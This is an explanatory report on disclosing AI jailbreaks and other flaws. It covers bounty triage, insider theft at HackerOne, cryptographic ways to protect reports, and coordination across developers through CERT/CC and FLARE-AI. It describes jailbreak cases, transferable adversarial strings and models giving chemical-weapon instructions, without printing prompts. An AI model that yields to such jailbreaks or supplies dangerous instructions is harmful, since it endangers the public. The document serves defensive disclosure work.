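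Some programmes demand more proof. GitHub has required a working demonstration of each bug since May 2026. Such requirements filter out fewer bad reports than they used to, because AI can often produce the demonstration with "a prompt or two", as Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop*. They can also exclude careful finders. Oyama and colleagues cite the security company GitGuardian, whose reports of leaked private keys earned nothing because triage staff wanted proof that would have required an actual attack.

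Automated triage puts the least burden on finders, provided it is accurate. HackenProof said in October that AI handled 70% of its submissions without human involvement and that it was aiming for 85% by the end of the year. HackerOne uses AI agents to close clear spam and duplicates. At HackenProof's volume, 70% is about 4,270 reports a month, so if the AI mishandled 1% of them, about 43 finders a month would get a wrong answer. Unusual reports, which may include the most valuable ones, are most at risk. People should therefore review a random sample of rejections, and finders should be able to ask for a human decision. Immunefi's tool warns finders of likely duplicates before they submit, which saves work on both sides.

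Every barrier that deters honest finders also has a downside for the developer. Oyama and colleagues modelled finders and attackers racing to discover the same serious flaws. In their main example, stricter platform rules cut the number of expert finders from about 26 to 9. Attackers don't use the platform, so the rules don't restrict them, and with fewer rivals they find more of the flaws first. The developer saves on triage and bounties but loses more to attacks.

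If the developer leaves its bounty unchanged, the rules are worthwhile only when triage is expensive enough, and that minimum cost is higher for developers that would suffer more from an attack. The platform may not notice the harm, because each remaining finder succeeds more often and the platform's statistics improve.

The model leaves out low-quality reports, so it omits the main benefit of the rules. Its example values are also illustrative. Its most useful result is a simple test that works without them. Attackers can exploit at most the flaws that finders no longer report, so a rule has certainly helped if

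savings > damage per attack × drop in valid severe reports

For example, a developer that saves $300,000 but loses four severe reports is better off if each flaw could cost it at most $50,000, or $200,000 in total. If a jailbreak could harm people outside the company, the damage estimate should include that harm, which makes it much less likely that the savings exceed the damage.

### Does the flood make intermediaries more useful?

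Platforms can spread triage work over many clients, and an account that sends junk to one programme can lose access to every client's programme. HackerOne's co-founder Michiel Prins told Computer Weekly (*Vulnerability reports*, 2026) that curl was not typical. He said open-source projects have small teams, while most customers use HackerOne's triage service and see only serious findings. He was defending his own product, but small teams clearly need help with triage the most.

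Curl's departure from HackerOne looks at first like evidence against platforms. Stenberg told Computer Weekly that the move had "an immense impact" on the number of reports. But curl dropped its rewards at the same time, and it returned to HackerOne a month later:

| Period | Where curl took reports | Reward | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | HackerOne | Yes | About twice as many reports as in 2024, under 5% real |
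| February 2026 | GitHub | No | Far fewer reports |
| From March 2026 | HackerOne | No | About twice the 2025 rate by April, 15–16% real |

Announcing curl's return to HackerOne in *curl security moves again*, Stenberg (2026) called the move to GitHub a mistake and left open whether it had contributed to the drop. The fabricated reports didn't come back when curl returned, which suggests that money had attracted them. But AI models improved in the same months, so curl's experience can't separate the two causes. HackerOne had also given Stenberg figures showing that reports to Ruby, Node.js and Rails, which paid bounties on the same platform, stayed flat or fell slightly while curl's rose, so offering bounties on a platform doesn't always bring many more reports. Node.js nevertheless complained of a surge in low-quality reports over the 2025 holidays.

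Curl went back because GitHub's reporting tool didn't let the team publish invalid reports, label fabricated ones or discuss a report without the finder seeing the discussion. Stenberg also expected to need information about how finders had behaved towards other projects. Fabricated and mass-produced reports have strengthened the case for a shared platform, even for a programme that pays nothing.

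Platforms do much less to relieve the shortage of people who can fix bugs. Help Net Security reported that about 70% of security leaders in HackerOne's research said confirmed findings were arriving faster than their teams could handle them. Curl announced that it would take no vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August 2026, except from customers with a paid support contract. Stenberg's posts from the period describe an exhausting number of accurate reports, although Root.cz's *Projekt curl nebude v létě přijímat hlášení o chybách, vývojáři chtějí klid* (2026) blamed the pause on poor AI-generated ones.

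Since 26 October, curl has asked finders to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly on GitHub and to use HackerOne only for high and critical ones. Stenberg (2026) reports in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that more than 90% of submissions in recent years fell below high severity. Most reports should therefore now bypass HackerOne. He hopes that outsiders will help check the reports and improve the fixes, and accepts that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit minor flaws. AI developers would find it hard to do the same for jailbreaks, because anyone could use one straight from a public report.

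## Can the intermediary be trusted with dangerous reports?

Jailbreak reports have to stay private until the developer acts on them, so an intermediary that serves many developers accumulates attacks that still work. HackerOne runs more than 1,950 programmes for clients including Anthropic, Goldman Sachs and the US Department of Defense, according to Xakep's *У HackerOne произошла утечка данных из-за взлома компании Navia* (2026).

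A platform also holds finders' names and payment details, and the identity checks that discourage junk reports add to these records. For AI flaws, the platform may hold the model's answers too. A report on ordinary software loses much of its value to criminals once users install the fix. But if Mara's report contains correct instructions for making a dangerous chemical, criminals can still use them after the developer fixes her jailbreak.

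A thief who copied a platform's whole database would get reports of unfixed flaws at many companies. HackerOne has not disclosed a theft on that scale, but one of its employees stole reports.

### The HackerOne employee who resubmitted reports

The employee started on 4 April 2022 and triaged reports for many of HackerOne's clients. The employee secretly resubmitted finders' reports to the same clients under the name "rzlr" to collect a second reward.

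One client, the software company Sage, dealt with rzlr weeks before HackerOne learned of the scheme. Sage told The Stack (2022) that rzlr had contacted it about a vulnerability on 9 May. Sage replied that it paid only for reports made through HackerOne. Rzlr then submitted the report there, and Sage refused to pay because another finder had already reported the flaw. Duplicate reports are routine, so this one gave Sage little reason to suspect theft.

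On 22 June, another client told HackerOne that it had received an intimidating message from outside the platform. The message described a flaw much like one in an earlier report, and the client explained in detail why it doubted that this was a coincidence. HackerOne's incident report, which Slashdot's *How Bug Bounty Platform HackerOne Handled Its Own 'Internal Threat' Actor* (2022) quotes at length, includes a timeline of the response:

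| Date in 2022 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 22 June | The client reported its suspicions |
| 23 June | HackerOne cut off the employee's access and locked the employee's laptop remotely |
| 24 June | HackerOne interviewed the employee |
| 27 June | HackerOne took possession of the laptop |
| 29 June | HackerOne had notified seven clients that it knew or suspected the employee had contacted |
| 30 June | HackerOne fired the employee |
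| 1 July | HackerOne published its incident report |

Investigators considered whether an outsider had broken into HackerOne's systems or into the account of a client, finder or analyst. They then checked who had opened the reports that clients found suspicious. Only one employee had opened all of them, according to Security Affairs' *Unfaithful HackerOne employee steals bug reports to claim additional bounties* (2022). HackerOne identified the likely culprit within 11 hours of hearing a client's detailed concerns. The employee had also created a fake finder account, which received a few bounties.

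HackerOne treated all of the employee's submissions as duplicates and said they had not affected the original finders' rewards. It found no evidence that the employee had misused the reports in any other way. These are the company's own findings. On Twitter, rzlr accused HackerOne of making "baseless claims" and others at the company of wrongdoing, but the report that supposedly documented this wrongdoing is not public.

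HackerOne's standard background, criminal and reference checks had not screened out the employee, according to TechTarget's *HackerOne incident raises concerns for insider threats*. The company promised better hiring checks, better logs, more staff to watch for insider threats, and software to detect unusual access to reports. It also planned to isolate data so that one person could expose less of it, and to test its defences with simulated attacks.

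When a critic said that too many employees could see the database, co-founder Alex Rice replied that this employee had needed access for daily work. That is a fair defence, but it means that any platform with human triagers has the same weakness. Ng reported that HackerOne expanded its triage team in 2026 to handle the surge in reports, so more people probably have this access now.

This employee was relatively easy to catch because the stolen reports went to companies that already had them. Andrew Braunberg, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told TechTarget that an insider who passed flaws to attackers might have been harder to catch. If a triager sold Mara's jailbreak to a criminal, there would be no suspicious duplicate, and the access log would record only that a triager had opened a report.

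### Accidents, suppliers and leaks at CERT/CC

In November 2019, a HackerOne analyst accidentally gave a finder a session cookie, the piece of data that keeps a user logged in. The finder could then see any report the analyst could see. He told HackerOne, which noticed his message two hours later and cancelled the cookie within minutes. SecurityWeek reported that the damage was limited because the analyst's account didn't cover all of HackerOne's clients. HackerOne paid the finder $20,000 and changed its system so that a staff session works only from the internet address where it began, according to PortSwigger's *Account takeover issue flagged through bug bounty platform’s own bug bounty program*.

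Attackers have since obtained HackerOne data through two of its suppliers. In August 2025, they used Drift, an outside application, to reach some of HackerOne's records in Salesforce, a customer database service. Hundreds of other companies were responding to the same attack. In *Salesforce-Connected Third-Party Drift Application Incident Response Update*, HackerOne's Entrekin and Rice (2025) wrote that the attackers had not reached any vulnerability data, and credited the company's policy of keeping different kinds of data apart.

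Between December 2025 and January 2026, attackers broke into Navia, which manages benefits for HackerOne's staff. They took personal data about 287 employees, including Social Security numbers and, in some cases, information about family members. Techzine's *HackerOne hit by data breach via third-party partner* (2026) warned that criminals could use the data for targeted phishing. The data could also help someone deceive or threaten the staff who read vulnerability reports, though it didn't include the reports themselves.

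Public coordinators have leaked reports too. In 2003, someone called Hack4life repeatedly posted CERT/CC's confidential advisories on a public mailing list. eWeek's *More CERT Documents Leaked* reported that CERT/CC suspected a person with legitimate access, while Hack4life claimed to have stolen the documents from CERT/CC's computers. eWeek's *CERT Seeks Source of Adobe PDF Flaw Leak* reported that a later leak, about a flaw in PDF readers, came from a message CERT/CC had sent to software makers entitled to early notice. Any company that a coordinator warns can therefore leak a report, even if the coordinator's own computers are secure.

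### Which protections stop which threats?

No single protection covers all of these cases:

| Protection | Threat it addresses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption to named recipients | A thief copies the database | A recipient is dishonest |
| Access by need | One employee or stolen account exposes everything | A triager steals the reports assigned to them |
| Access logs | Nobody can tell who took a report | The theft looks like normal work |
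| Separate triage and payment | A triager approves a reward for an accomplice | Two employees cooperate |
| Deletion dates | Old reports pile up | Someone copied a report before its deletion |
| Redacted proofs | Dangerous answers spread along with the report | A dispute depends on the missing details |
| Vetted specialists | Unsuitable staff read weapons-related content | A specialist becomes dishonest later |

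A report can be encrypted to named recipients, who each have a public key that anyone can use to lock a message and a private key that unlocks it. Mara's browser could lock her report so that only one triager and the developer's safety team could open it. The platform would store the locked report, but its other employees couldn't read it. This wouldn't have stopped the HackerOne employee from stealing reports that they had to read for their job.

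Letting triagers open only the reports they need limits how much a dishonest one can take, though it doesn't change the chance that the platform has hired someone dishonest. Suppose a platform holds 1,000 unrepaired flaws and employs 20 triagers. One dishonest triager can expose all 1,000 flaws if everyone can open every report, but only 50 if each triager can open just the 50 reports assigned to them.

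Logs are most useful when there is a reason to check them, as there was in 2022. For jailbreaks, a platform could create such a reason by placing a few decoy reports in its database, each with a distinctive prompt that appears nowhere else. If anyone other than an assigned tester entered that prompt into the chatbot, the developer would see it in its logs and know that someone had leaked the report. Most makers of ordinary software can't watch for this, because their customers run the software on their own computers. A careful thief might avoid decoys, or use stolen prompts only on an open model with no central logs.

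Separating triage from payment means the person who judges a report can't also approve the reward. The employee who approves it should check who is being paid, for instance by comparing the finder's bank account with those of the platform's staff.

Deleting reports on a schedule limits how many a thief could steal at once. A platform that receives 100 dangerous reports a month holds about 2,400 if it keeps each for two years, but about 300 if it keeps each for three months. Somebody still needs to keep the prompt from each report to test whether later retraining makes the jailbreak work again. The platform could delete the model's dangerous answers early and keep only the prompt.

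Mara can also leave the most dangerous details out of her report. She could give the conversation's ID, the opening of each answer and a list of what the rest contained. The triager would see that the model hadn't refused, and the developer could read the full answers in its own logs. But Anthropic pays more for detailed and accurate answers, so someone has to read them in full before setting the reward.

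Whoever grades a dangerous report has to know enough biology or chemistry to tell a working recipe from a plausible mistake. That knowledge also makes a dishonest specialist more dangerous than an ordinary triager. Background checks help, but HackerOne's experience shows that they can miss dishonest employees. A platform could employ very few such specialists and require two of them to open a report together. It could also leave the grading to the developer or to a government institute with security-cleared staff, although the developer would then be back to judging reports about its own model.

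### Why illegal images need a separate route

Even with these protections, a platform should not collect sexual images of children. Longpre and colleagues treat such reports as strict-liability cases, in which a person can break the law without meaning any harm. If a finder attached an image as evidence, the platform would store a copy, and its staff could commit a further offence by passing it to the developer.

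These cases should therefore go to organisations with the legal authority to handle them, such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the US or the Internet Watch Foundation in the UK. Their staff can also consider whether an image shows a real child who needs help, which bounty triagers are not equipped to do. A reward would also give people a reason to produce more images as proof.

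Child safety experts warned Longpre and colleagues that reporting forms could lead people to spread illegal material by accident. An intermediary's form should therefore open with a question about such material, as FLARE-AI's does, before it offers any way to attach files. It should tell the finder to stop testing, not to save or send the output, and to follow the authority's instructions. The developer could use the conversation's ID to find the output, and may have its own legal duty to report it.

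### Proving a claim without showing the report

Cryptography can reduce how much a finder has to trust the intermediary. The simplest tool is a hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a document. Changing one letter of the document gives a completely different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the text.

Suppose Mara finishes her report on 3 May, adds a long random number to the end, and publishes the hash with that date. If Tom reports the same jailbreak a week later, Mara can show her report and the random number to a judge, who recalculates the hash. If it matches, her report existed on 3 May. The random number prevents anyone from confirming a guess at the prompt by checking it against the published hash.

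Hashes could also help with finders' suspicion that platforms falsely close reports as duplicates. If a platform published the hash of every report on arrival, it could point Mara to an older hash when it rejected her report as a duplicate. An independent judge could then open the older report and check that it described the same flaw. However, publishing a hash takes almost no effort, so someone could publish thousands for speculative reports and later reveal the one that proved correct. A programme could discourage this by accepting a hash as proof of priority only if the full report follows within a few days.

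Secret sharing splits a key among several holders. Suppose the key that unlocks an archive of reports is the number 42. The platform chooses another number at random, say 7, and uses the line

f(x) = 42 + 7x

The intermediary gives f(1) = 49 to a university and f(2) = 56 to a public coordinator, and keeps f(3) = 63. It then destroys the original key. Any two holders can recover the key by drawing the line through their points and reading its value at x = 0, which is 42. One point alone doesn't determine the key, because lines through it can cross x = 0 at any value. Real systems use much larger numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a single share reveals nothing about the key.

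If each holder has a 5% chance of suffering a breach in a given year, and the breaches are independent, the chance that at least two suffer one is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

compared with 5% for a single holder. But whenever a triager needs to read a report, two holders have to combine their shares, and the triager can then copy it. Secret sharing is therefore best for reports that nobody needs to read at the moment, such as old prompts kept for later tests. If two of the three holders lose their shares, the archive is gone.

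### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a finder show that she knows a working exploit without revealing it. As a toy example, suppose a program crashes if someone enters a number whose square leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 77. Mara knows that 10 works, because 10² = 100 = 77 + 23. She proves it to the platform as follows:

1. She picks a random number, say 6, and sends its square, 36.
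2. The platform flips a coin and asks for either her random number or that number multiplied by her secret.
3. If it asks for the random number, she sends 6, and the platform checks that 6² = 36.
4. If it asks for the product, she sends 60. The platform checks that 60² and 36 × 23 leave the same remainder when divided by 77. Both leave 58.

Someone who doesn't know the secret can prepare for only one of the two questions, so she fails half the time. After 20 rounds with a new random number each time, her chance of passing them all is about one in a million. The platform never sees both answers for the same random number, so it can't calculate the secret from them. With numbers this small, it could still find the secret, 10, by searching, but with numbers hundreds of digits long the search would be hopeless.

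A proof about real software requires converting each step of the program into equations like these. In 2023, researchers at the US company Galois and their collaborators did this with a tool called Cheesecloth. It produced zero-knowledge proofs of known flaws in older versions of widely used programs, including Heartbleed, a data leak in the encryption library OpenSSL. Hashes and secret sharing are easier to adopt because they work on any file, including a jailbreak report.

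A zero-knowledge proof requires a fixed program and an exact definition of failure. Heartbleed meets both conditions because OpenSSL's code is public and the flaw lets a program read memory it should not. Mara doesn't have a closed chatbot's weights or system prompt, and the developer can change both without telling her. Even with an open model, the proof would have to cover billions of calculations for every word of the answer.

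"Dangerously detailed chemistry" is also hard to express as an equation. A second model could grade the answers, but the proof would then show only that Mara's prompt had satisfied the grader. If the prompt is hidden, a dishonest finder could also paste a recipe into the prompt and ask the chatbot to repeat it. Someone would have to read the prompt to rule this out, unless the definition of failure excluded every such trick.

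A developer could offer a simpler proof by digitally signing each conversation, together with the date and model version. Mara could then show an intermediary that her transcript was genuine even if the model had since changed. The intermediary would still have to read the transcript, but it wouldn't have to reproduce the jailbreak to know it had happened.

### When is it safer to go straight to the developer?

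The developer has to see a report to fix the flaw, so adding an intermediary always increases the number of people who could leak it. Mara could encrypt her report and send it directly to the developer's safety team. If five people there read it and each has a 0.5% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 2.5%. Adding four readers at a platform, each with the same chance of leaking it, would raise that to about 4.4%.

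However, a report sent directly to the developer may still leak. Microsoft gives selected security companies early details of flaws in its products so they can protect their customers. In 2025, it sent them notices about a flaw in its SharePoint software on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, and hackers exploited SharePoint that summer. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative thought the most likely explanation was that someone in the programme had used the information to create the exploits, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw* (2025).

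Nobody has publicly proved that a leak occurred. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) reported that Microsoft nevertheless limited early notices for companies in countries that require them to report vulnerabilities to their governments. Those countries would include China. Finders should therefore ask any developer or intermediary receiving a report who else will see it and whether a government can demand it.

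A direct report can also go unanswered, as Kuszmar's did, and the flaw then stays open for attackers to find. Let i be the extra chance of a leak through the intermediary, h the chance per week that an attacker discovers the flaw independently, and w the number of weeks by which the intermediary speeds up the repair. If a leak and an independent discovery would do equal harm, the intermediary reduces the overall risk when

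i < h × w

If someone else has a 1% chance of discovering the flaw each week, and the intermediary gets it repaired six weeks sooner, the intermediary is worth using as long as it adds less than about 6 percentage points to the chance of a leak. If the developer would have repaired the flaw just as quickly without the intermediary, using one only adds risk.

A direct channel therefore makes the most sense for a very dangerous flaw in one developer's model, if the developer responds quickly and the finder doesn't expect a dispute. An intermediary is more valuable when the developer has ignored the report, denies the flaw, or refuses to pay.

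Mara doesn't have to know in advance which of these will happen. She could send the full report directly to the developer and give an intermediary only the report's hash, the date and a description without the prompt or the answers. If the developer responded well, the intermediary would never need to see the dangerous part. If the developer didn't, Mara could give the full report to a judge, who could use the hash to confirm that she hadn't changed it since.

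## Who tells the other developers when one flaw affects many models?

Often nobody tells the other developers unless the finder contacts each of them. The first developer to receive a report has little reason to warn its rivals, and the finder may have signed an agreement that seems to forbid telling them. A coordinator can notify them instead, as CERT/CC did for two jailbreaks in 2025. Researchers have also proposed a permanent centre for flaws in AI systems, but it was still a proposal in August 2026.

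### Why flaws transfer

Flaws often transfer between models that have similar training data or designs, as Ruth Appel explained in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025). The best-known demonstration is a 2023 study by Zou and colleagues, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They used open models, whose inner workings anyone can inspect, to search automatically for strings of characters that stopped a model from refusing requests. Some of these strings also worked on other companies' closed models, which only their developers can inspect. An attacker could therefore develop an attack on an open model and use it against a closed one.

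In April 2025, CERT/CC described two jailbreaks written in ordinary language. David Kuszmar's affected eight services, and Jacob Liddle's affected seven of the same eight. CERT/CC rated each as low in severity on its own, but thought the number of affected services made an attack more likely.

Some jailbreaks work on one model but not on others. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) mention research by one of them that combined simple, publicly known techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of the four advanced models it tested. Someone therefore has to test a jailbreak on each model to find out which developers need to know about it.

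### Why the first developer keeps quiet

Suppose four developers each learn of one transferable flaw a year. Warning the other three costs a developer $10,000 in staff time, and each warning it receives saves it $50,000. If all four share what they know, each receives three warnings and gains

3 × $50,000 − $10,000 = $140,000

If the other three developers share their flaws, a developer that keeps its own secret still receives their warnings and gains $150,000. Keeping quiet saves it $10,000 whatever the others do, but if all four keep quiet, none gains anything.

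The example leaves out another reason not to warn competitors, which is that a warning shows them where the developer's own safeguards failed. It also leaves out some reasons to share. A disaster at one company could bring stricter rules for all of them, and a group of developers could expel a member that never contributes, though the group couldn't easily tell whether that member was hiding reports or had none to share. In their survey for FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

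Fear of lawsuits may also discourage developers from responding to reports, because a written record of a known risk could later help someone prove negligence. Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) in October 2025, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suggest liability as a possible reason for such silence, but an understaffed safety team would explain it equally well.

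A finder may not be free to warn the other developers. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, it is unclear whether the non-disclosure agreements for Anthropic's and OpenAI's biology programmes allow a finder to report a transferable jailbreak to a second developer. Anthropic's unpaid programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 has no such agreement and explicitly lets finders tell other affected companies. Anthropic could therefore add the same permission to its biology programme without inventing a new procedure.

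Even a finder who is free to tell everyone has to fill in a different form for each developer. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

### From an appeals panel to a coordination centre

Cattell and colleagues' 2024 proposal for Coordinated Flaw Disclosure mainly concerned disputes between a finder and a single developer. Each developer would publish an extended model card stating what its system is for and which known problems it doesn't expect to fix within a year. A finder would submit sample inputs and outputs that contradict the card. The developer would check whether the samples support the claim, then whether the behaviour contradicts the card. If the developer rejected the report, the finder could appeal to the independent panel.

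Since the card determines what counts as a flaw, the same behaviour can be a flaw in one model and not in another. Suppose one developer promises in its card that its chatbot won't help with dangerous chemistry, while another warns in its card that its model has no protections. Mara's report of her museum-catalogue jailbreak would then be valid only for the first developer.

A "common use" clause would make it harder for developers to avoid reports by writing a narrow card. If enough people used a model for a purpose not listed on its card, flaws in that use would become reportable. The panel could also recommend publishing a harmful problem that fell outside the card. But the procedure sends each report to one developer and has no step for warning others whose models share the flaw.

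*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and 33 co-authors, proposed such a step. Longpre and Appel summarise its three requests in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. First, finders should use a standard report that identifies the system, explains how to reproduce the flaw, names the policy it violates, and gives the share of attempts that produce the bad output. Second, developers should open reporting programmes that cover safety and trustworthiness as well as security, and offer a safe harbour to finders who follow the rules.

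The third request was for an AI Disclosure Coordination Center, which would receive reports and pass them to everyone who could help fix the flaw. That could include the suppliers of training data, the model's developer, the sites that host copies of it, and companies that build apps on it. For sensitive flaws, the centre would decide how long to wait before telling the public and handle requests for more time. The co-authors came from 24 organisations, including Google, Microsoft, HackerOne and Bugcrowd, but co-authorship doesn't commit their employers to anything.

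In April 2025, Stanford HAI reported that the team was discussing a pilot of the centre with possible partners. More than a year later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave were still calling for someone to set up a similar clearinghouse, one that would also grade every jailbreak on one scale, pay bounties, and publish how long each developer takes to fix flaws. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of the large developers. He writes that even with FAR.AI's contacts, developers dispute the severity of its findings and set their own timetables for repairs.

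Neither proposal settles who would govern the centre. Longpre and Appel describe its tasks without naming an operator. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation, but they would have developers pay for the bounties and help write the severity scale, which could give the centre the same conflict of interest as a hosted platform. At a minimum, the centre would need fixed rules on who receives a warning and when, so that a large contributor couldn't delay a warning to a smaller rival.

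### How FLARE-AI sends one report to several recipients

FLARE-AI, which Longpre and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, automates part of the centre's work. If Mara used it to report her jailbreak, she would go through these steps:

1. She answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Her answers are no, yes and no, so the system treats her report as a vulnerability. Other combinations lead to a form for incidents or hazards, and a yes to the third question stops the normal process.
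2. She fills in six required fields: an identifier for herself, the affected system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact, and the time. She can leave out her contact details. Optional fields, such as her success rate and the conversation's ID, bring the total to as many as 30.
3. The system turns her answers into a file that other programs can read. The file uses JSON-LD, a format that labels how pieces of information relate to each other. A recipient's software can tell from it which company makes the affected model, for example, without a person having to read the description.
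4. The system suggests recipients based on the models she named and the type of flaw. She can add or remove names, or simply download the file and send it herself.
5. The system delivers the report by email or directly into the recipients' own software. By default, it keeps no central copy.

The design came from a survey of 12 reporting systems. Three allowed anonymous reports, nine offered a way to make a flaw public, and eight had some process for coordinating with other organisations. An organisation with such a process doesn't necessarily warn every affected developer. The eight include Anthropic's and OpenAI's forms on the hosted platforms, each of which accepts reports only about its own company's systems.

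Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Nine worked for AI developers, four for coordination bodies and three for bounty platforms. Finders wanted a short form, while the people who receive reports wanted more detail, so FLARE-AI has few required fields and many optional ones. Some security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had found before. They pointed out practical problems, such as the lack of an "unknown" option for finders who can't tell which model they are using.

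These sessions tested whether people could use the form, but not whether developers fix flaws sooner. Longpre and colleagues left the effects on reporting, triage and coordination to later research. They also consulted mostly North American and European organisations, although transferable flaws can affect models from anywhere, including China's DeepSeek.

There is little evidence that the system has been used since its launch on 1 July 2026. At launch, Zhu and colleagues called it a demo that could deliver reports to only a few organisations. A month later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave described it as early-stage and dependent on developers' willingness to take part. Neither account includes the number of reports sent or flaws repaired.

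FLARE-AI's form has a field for when the finder intends to publish, but even with every connection working, the system wouldn't negotiate a date with the recipients. If Mara sends her report to four developers, she still has to get them to agree on an embargo, unless she also selects a coordinator that will do it for her.

### One flaw, four developers

Suppose Mara's jailbreak works on models from four developers, A, B, C and D, and she takes it to a coordinator. The coordinator tests her prompt on each model, then tells all four developers on the same day and proposes a 45-day embargo. In Kuszmar's first case, the same amount of time passed between CERT/CC's warning to OpenAI and publication.

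| Day | What happens | Developers still affected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The coordinator tells all four developers | 4 |
| 10 | A adds a filter | 3 |
| 20 | B adds a filter | 2 |
| 30 | C finishes retraining its model | 1 |
| 45 | The embargo is due to end, but D asks for 75 more days | 1 |
| 120 | D expects to finish its repair | 0 |

With ordinary software, three repairs out of four would protect most users, because an attacker can't use D's flaw to break into A's product. But someone who wants instructions for a dangerous chemical can switch to D's chatbot, so the first three repairs do little to protect the public from that person as long as D's model is just as capable and easy to reach. If the flaw were instead a prompt injection that steals users' email, each repair would immediately protect that developer's customers.

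Early repairs can also reveal the flaw. If A's chatbot suddenly refuses harmless questions about museum catalogues, an attacker may guess why and try museum catalogues on the other three chatbots. The coordinator could ask all four developers to release their repairs together, but A's users would then have to wait for the slowest company. That delay might be sensible for the chemistry jailbreak, but it would be a bad choice for the email flaw.

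On day 45, the coordinator has to decide whether to give D more time. Part of the answer depends on how likely it is that someone else will find the flaw. If h is the chance of that in any one week, the chance that it happens within w weeks is

1 − (1 − h)^w

With h = 1%, the chance is about 6% by day 45 and 16% by day 120. The jailbreak would probably stay secret, so giving D more time makes sense. With h = 10%, the chance is 49% by day 45 and 84% by day 120. An attacker may already have the jailbreak by day 45, and a longer embargo would mainly keep it from people who could defend against it, such as businesses with products built on D's model. Jailbreaks that combine simple public techniques, like those in the research Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention, probably belong in this second group.

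If the coordinator gives D more time, it should ask for something in return, such as blocking the exact prompt immediately, limiting access to the affected feature, and reporting progress every two weeks. The coordinator could also grant 30 days at a time instead of all 75 at once. Without a final date, D would have little reason to hurry, and its delay would keep Mara from publishing.

As a compromise, the coordinator could publish in two stages. On day 45, it could announce that it had found a jailbreak affecting several developers, without describing the technique, and publish the rest after D's repair. Naming the three developers that had finished their repairs would give them credit and put pressure on D, but attackers could also work out who was missing from the list and target that developer's model.

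By day 20, A and B have repaired their models, but C and D have not. If someone posts the prompt on social media that day, the coordinator should tell all four at once and end the embargo, since secrecy no longer keeps the prompt from attackers. C might release an unfinished filter, and D might switch off the affected feature until it has a better fix. The coordinator could then publish a warning that doesn't repeat the prompt.

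The consequences for whoever broke the embargo are fairly mild. If Mara did it, she might lose her reward and her place in private programmes. If one of the developers did it, the coordinator could give that company less notice next time, but this would leave the company's users exposed for longer. The coordinator might not know who was responsible, but it could prepare for this by giving each developer a slightly different wording of the prompt, so that a leaked copy would point to its source.

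### Who could coordinate?

CERT/CC is the most obvious candidate because it already handles reports about jailbreaks. It runs VINCE, an online system where finders, companies and coordinators work on a case together, and FLARE-AI can send reports to it. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, staff from CERT/CC and an AI security team at the same institute will review these reports and, when warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also issue CVE numbers and public notes, which reach businesses that have built products on a vulnerable model.

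The disclosure of the two 2025 jailbreaks was less tidy than the example above. CERT/CC notified OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek on 6 March, Meta on 18 March, and X, the company it listed for the chatbot Grok, on 8 April. It published a public note on 25 April, so the first five had 50 days' notice, Meta had 38 and X had 17. The note doesn't explain the difference. It also names Microsoft's Copilot as affected, but Microsoft isn't on the list of companies CERT/CC notified.

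CERT/CC wrote that various affected companies had provided statements and changed their services. But the only statement in its note is DeepSeek's, and CERT/CC recorded receiving none from the other six companies listed. DeepSeek regarded the problem as a traditional jailbreak. Its status for Kuszmar's method is "not affected", although the same note lists its service among those the method worked on. Readers therefore can't tell which models were safe by the day of publication. CERT/CC warned seven competitors about the same flaw, which no developer had an incentive to do, but it couldn't make them answer.

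The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has helped create a much larger clearinghouse called Gold Eagle. Gold (2026) reported in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* that the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon run it together. Engineers from government and industry check incoming vulnerabilities, decide which are most urgent, and work on repairs. Gold Eagle deals with flaws that AI models find in ordinary software, so the name "AI clearinghouse" is slightly misleading. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes Gold Eagle without mentioning jailbreaks or other flaws in the models themselves.

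Gold Eagle could still help indirectly. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, it checks reports and removes duplicates before they reach VINCE, which remains CISA's main disclosure tool. That might leave the specialists more time for reports about AI models, or it might overwhelm them with software cases.

The White House (2026) promised that Gold Eagle would receive and patch vulnerabilities at a speed and scale "never seen before". In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts said the government's promises were overblown, though they thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first. CISA also wants AI companies to take a bigger part in the CVE programme, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026).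 This would improve the public record of AI flaws, but rival developers wouldn't learn of a flaw from its catalogue entry any earlier than the public.

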